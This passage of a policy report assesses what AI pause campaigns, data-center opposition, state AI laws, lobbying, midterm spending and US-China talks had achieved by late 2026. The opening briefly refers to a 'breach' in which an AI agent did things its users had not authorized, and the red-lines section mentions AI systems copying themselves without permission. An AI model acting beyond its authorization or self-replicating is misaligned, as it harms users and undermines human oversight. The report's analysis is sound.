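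Ordinary business reasons may be enough to explain why OpenAI shelved the release, with or without protests. Customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorized, and OpenAI would have been liable for some of the damage.

There is little direct evidence of campaigners' influence. Altman said in July that he was "a little surprised that more people" weren't reacting to the breach as strongly as he was, which doesn't sound like someone giving in to public pressure. The pauses also didn't match any main group's demands. But campaigners may have had a slower influence by spending three years making the idea of a pause familiar. The September organizers were fairly modest about their influence. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race told KTVU that politicians and chief executives were making "some pushes" towards restraint, and that the movement still needed a groundswell of public support.

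Amodei's essay is harder to attribute to a single incident. He published it on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned from his company and about six weeks after he had signed the employees' letter. Its title echoes the letter's, and he gave a similar reason, that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He seems to have taken the idea more from colleagues than from marchers. But Amodei has worried about AI risk for longer than PauseAI has existed, and he may simply have decided to say so more forcefully.

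As far as anyone can tell, these campaigns delayed AI development by weeks at most. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Staff who can't train one model can often work on another, so a two-week pause may delay progress by less than two weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. This comes closest to what campaigners want, and goes further than the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race had asked for. The marches two weeks earlier might have encouraged Amodei, but so might his own essay, the employees' letter or the results of the November elections. Six weeks could matter in this industry, but if Anthropic spends them preparing a bigger training run, or if OpenAI and Google use them to move ahead, the next generation of models may arrive at about the same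 time as it would have without the delay.

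## What campaigns aimed at governments have achieved

OpenAI could end its training pause whenever it liked, but a company can't lift a halt that a government has ordered. So far, campaigners have won such orders only against data centers. By late 2026, American towns, counties and states had blocked or delayed more than a hundred of these projects, but no government had limited how powerful a model its own companies could train.

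### How many data centers opponents have stopped

Three organizations count the American data center projects that local opposition has disrupted. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs, includes both blocked and delayed projects in its totals. Heatmap Pro, part of the climate news site Heatmap, and a tracker called Relae count only cancellations. Data Center Watch's totals below come from its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap Pro's figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Relae's come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

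| Counted by | Period | Outcome | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to early 2025 | Blocked | Not given | $18 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Two years to early 2025 | Delayed | Not given | $46 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
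| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | Not given |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's first total separates blocked projects from delayed ones, and opponents had permanently blocked only 28% of the projects by value. The later totals combine the two, so the $130 billion for early 2026 includes projects that may just open late.

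Heatmap Pro's figures suggest that more of the disruption is now permanent. About half of its $260 billion in cancellations comes from the third quarter, which leaves roughly $130 billion for the first half of the year. Data Center Watch counted $198 billion in projects blocked or delayed in those six months. If both were following the same projects, opponents had ended about two-thirds of them by value. But Heatmap Pro's values are also high, since its third-quarter figure is twice Relae's. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so project counts are safer to compare than dollar values. Relae counted 7 cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later.

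Cancellations aren't always final. Local governments rejected seven of Relae's 16 projects and ruled out four more through zoning bans, but developers withdrew the other five and could apply in another county. In Pennsylvania, opposition has halted or delayed more than a quarter of the 90-plus planned projects. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* describes one project that developers kept pursuing after officials rejected it. A resident said the developers had offered households $10,000 each to support it.

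### Peculiar, Missouri, and two other towns

Data center opponents won an early victory in Peculiar, a town of about 5,600 people south of Kansas City. In 2024 the developer Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data center on farmland there. The city had already added data centers to the uses its zoning code allowed, so the project seemed likely to go ahead. Residents organized under the name "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar", put up yard signs and filled public meetings. Their complaints included noise and property values. That October, the board of aldermen voted unanimously to remove data centers from the zoning code, which ended the project.

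The residents had to persuade only a handful of local politicians, not Diode, and those politicians would face them at the next election. But AI companies lost very little. Google and Meta were both building large data centers on the other side of Kansas City, and Diode could look for land elsewhere.

Opponents of a proposed data center in New Brunswick, New Jersey, won in less than two weeks. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes more than 300 people crowding into a room built for 80 on a February evening. The council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the site's redevelopment plan and restore a park it had originally planned there. The data center would have been 27,000 square feet, far too small to matter for training a frontier model.

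The township board in Saline, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a much larger project, a $16 billion data center, but the developer sued and the township settled. Fortune reports that construction began weeks after the vote. Of these three projects, this is the only one that opponents failed to stop, and it matters most to frontier AI because OpenAI and Oracle plan to use the site. In response to lawsuits like this one, Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill in June 2026 to protect towns from federal lawsuits by developers whose data centers they reject.

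### Statewide moratoriums and the Sanders bill

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centers. The bill would have blocked those that need 20 megawatts or more until 2027, while a new council studied their effects on the grid and on electricity prices. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it (vanden Heuvel, 2026, *From Universities to the Vatican, the AI Backlash Can't Be Ignored*).

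In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium on her own authority, signing an executive order that paused state permits for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more. Texas followed that summer, which was more surprising because the state is Republican and one of the main places where companies are building. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects and a pause in connecting them to the grid. He also told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centers. The law firm Bracewell expected that pause to last until the grid operator finished its review in mid-December.

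Neither governor was trying to stop superintelligence. Abbott's order concerned electricity, and a developer that could resolve concerns about its power supply could expect a permit once the review ended. The Texas pause is therefore a success for people worried about the grid, and if it also helped PauseAI, it did so by coincidence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did connect the two in March 2026, when they introduced a federal bill for a national moratorium on data-center construction. *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026) quotes Ocasio-Cortez as saying that the moratorium should last until the country has a framework for the "existential harm" AI poses to society. A federal law would have a big advantage over a local ban, because developers couldn't avoid it by building in another county or state.

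The bill had no chance in a Republican Congress, but its prospects improved when Democrats won both chambers in November. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House committee that decides which bills reach the floor, was among those who then urged a national moratorium. But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

A milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, got much further, passing the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 52 votes to 0 in July. It would require regulators to charge large data centers for their own grid upgrades, so that other customers don't pay for them. This could make data centers easier to build, because it would remove one of the main reasons people oppose them.

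### Do blocked sites slow AI?

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared active restrictions on data centers with the records of thousands of projects and concluded that local moratoriums and New York's pause were likely to delay three of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The three projects would have 2.3 gigawatts of capacity in total, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have in 2027, which is more than double the 2026 figure. If capacity doubles every year, losing 6% of it sets construction back by about a month.

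Most of the moratoriums did not stop the projects they were aimed at. They usually stop a local government from accepting new applications and don't cancel approvals it has already given. Some expire before a developer needs its next permit, and others cover a project that is already waiting for equipment or a court ruling. Michigan has 45 moratoriums, but they affect almost none of the capacity planned there. SpaceX plans to build near Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply.

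Some places adopt moratoriums before anyone has proposed a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, and Independence County, Arkansas, both did so in August. These moratoriums may keep developers away later, but counting them alongside Peculiar exaggerates what opponents have stopped so far.

The SemiAnalysis estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause, which could be bigger than all the others. It also covers only moratoriums, while Heatmap Pro and Relae include projects that local governments rejected individually. Those rejections should still have lowered the firm's overall forecast, but it had "barely moved" in 12 months. In an earlier analysis, SemiAnalysis said its forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centers that the biggest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that operators rent out.

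But 22 of the 38 gigawatts were already under construction, and most of the rest had financing. Most projects that towns cancel in 2026 would have opened after 2027, so any serious effect on AI would show up later in the decade. Opponents may be slowing development in a way that no current forecast captures, or they may only be changing where projects are built, as Archie Hall of The Economist suspected after visiting Michigan and Ohio.

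There is some evidence of relocation in Europe. The consultancy DatacenterHawk found that the Nordic countries' share of European data centers rose from under 10% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23%. Cold weather and cheap power probably explain much of this, but local resistance may have contributed. Ireland's rising electricity demand led to a ban, and Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest sites, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Worldwide, companies leased a record 18 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026).

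Moving a project still costs money, since developers spend heavily before they have permission to build, and each rejection makes the next project riskier to finance. Channel NewsAsia's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports that 138 investment funds sold all their data-center shares that quarter, while 119 bought some for the first time. Worry about political restrictions after the midterms had dampened investors' enthusiasm. But the number of institutions holding these shares fell by less than 1%, and the filings don't record why anyone sold.

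For campaigners who want to halt frontier training, opposing data centers is therefore more useful for gaining allies and political experience than for limiting computing power. A laboratory will protect its largest training sites first and go without smaller ones if it has to. Only a national moratorium, or opposition in most of the places with enough electricity, would be likely to cause a shortage that a laboratory couldn't avoid by moving.

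### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

State legislators have had more success with rules for AI companies than with limits on AI, though their first big attempt, California's SB 1047, failed. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security.

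Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down, and it doesn't restrict which models a company can train.

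New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the closest thing to a halt in either state's law. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law, then signed it that December. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

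In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. The ban covers only one use of AI and protects a licensed profession, so it attracted far less opposition than a limit on training would have.

There is little sign that calls for a halt helped the California and New York laws. The Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53 and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. PauseAI was active earlier, and its demands may have made both bills look moderate, but the bills got weaker as the movement grew. A simpler explanation for SB 53's passage is that Wiener removed what companies had disliked most in SB 1047. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

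There isn't much evidence of harm, either. SB 1047's opponents said its supporters were worried about science fiction, and being associated with people who wanted a halt can't have helped. But Newsom objected to the bill's design, and companies had plenty of reasons to resist liability regardless of what PauseAI did.

Proposing modest laws hasn't protected legislators from federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that gave the attorney general broad authority to sue states over their AI laws and told regulators to withhold money for broadband and other projects from states that kept them. The order threatened dozens of ordinary safety and consumer protection laws, none of which stopped anyone from training a model. Trump followed it in March 2026 with a framework for overriding state laws, vanden Heuvel and Nichols report. This gives some support to the campaigners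 who decided after SB 1047 that they might as well ask for more.

The Overton argument looks stronger for data centers. Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium after a state senator had proposed three years, and the House committee approved its electricity bill four months after Sanders had proposed stopping all construction. In both cases a politician could offer something milder to people who were already angry. But the anger might have been enough by itself, since 52 members of both parties would have known without Sanders that voters dislike high electricity bills.

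### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI tries to persuade legislators directly. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 British legislators, split roughly equally among MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the end of 2025 the group said it had briefed more than 150, and more than 100 had signed its statement, which recognizes extinction risk from AI and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

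That is an impressive response for a small group without a large membership. It also suggests that many politicians had said nothing about extinction because nobody had asked them to. But those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than average, and a backbencher or a peer risks very little by signing.

Since then, supporters have asked questions and the Lords has debated superintelligence, but no law has followed. In July 2024 the Labour government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it still hadn't introduced a bill. ControlAI's supporters were therefore unable to get ministers to keep that promise, let alone agree to a ban. The group has had much less success with ministers, who decide which bills get time in Parliament, than with members who have no say in that decision.

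In the data center dispute in Peculiar, the aldermen heard fewer arguments about extinction than a British peer briefed by ControlAI, but they faced a room full of angry voters and had the power to act that evening. ControlAI has the names of legislators who agree with it, but it doesn't yet have many constituents who would punish legislators who do nothing.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

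Two groups of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override the states'. Public First, backed partly by Anthropic, supports stricter regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results.

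| Group | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but that doesn't mean the industry did better, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who had hardly any record on AI. It lost most of the close races it spent on, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its worst loss was the defeat of Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a committee close to it had spent $4.8 million on her.

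Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. But it lost its most expensive contest with Leading the Future. In June Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, so money alone didn't decide the race. His defeat could still scare other legislators, who may notice that he lost but not how much each side spent.

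Neither group campaigned for a halt. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI, and Public First's best-known backer runs one of the companies that PauseAI wants to stop. No comparable committee supported an end to frontier training. Among the smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, and both lost.

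Data centers were an issue in more races than AI safety was. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both unseated Republican incumbents after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers. Hinojosa beat Abbott despite his permit pause. Paige Cognetti, the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, beat Bresnahan after accusing him of supporting data centers while holding investments in companies linked to them.

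These victories are hard to attribute to AI as an issue, because Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. In exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But people can name several major factors, and many of these voters would have chosen the same party anyway. Before the election, Data Center Watch saw limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides races. A fair test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centers with Democrats in similar districts who hardly mentioned them.

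The results probably matter more for what politicians now believe. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's committees changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation in September. Legislators who feared the industry's money now have less reason to fear it. But a new member of Congress who won by attacking data centers has promised voters cheaper electricity rather than a treaty on superintelligence.

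### Red lines and a draft treaty

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. Suggested red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without human permission. Companies could keep training larger models as long as they respected these limits, so a red line is easier to accept than a halt. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

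Two months later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would stop frontier training altogether. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could check. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

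These limits are much stricter than PauseAI's. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the model that prompted the first pause letter, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is 20 times the proposed maximum, so nobody could legally train a new model that large. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would visit many universities and ordinary companies as well as the frontier laboratories. The institute set the limits this low because it expects algorithms to improve. The draft is a useful, detailed answer to the objection that a ban is too vague to enforce, but no government has publicly adopted it as a negotiating position.

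### The White House accord and the talks with China

In Washington, calls for binding rules produced a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory from January 2026. The accord may make it easier to notice when a company takes a risk, but it doesn't require the company to stop.

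The talks between the United States and China have moved further than many campaigners expected. After a summit in Washington in September, the two countries announced a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The channel would only help after something had gone wrong, but it could matter in an emergency, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and each government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

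On 14 November, marchers in about 20 cities called for a treaty banning superintelligence. Five days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's statement and a much more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

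If Bessent is right, this is close to one of the red lines the 2025 signatories wanted. It would also go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has published a binding text, and nobody has explained how either side could check the other's weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned one. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the September incident channel were still unsettled.

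On the same day, Trump ruled out what the marchers wanted. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told the APEC leaders that AI has "some bad elements", but that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and won't allow anything to "control or stifle" AI. Xi sounds more willing to cooperate, but he has been promoting open-source AI to developing countries, which would make a later halt harder to enforce.

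The Shenzhen meeting took place during a new dispute over American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Those restrictions are the closest any major government has come to limiting the computing power available for frontier training. They give American officials practice in controlling chips, but because Washington uses them to stay ahead of China, they also make it harder to convince Beijing that a joint limit would be fair.
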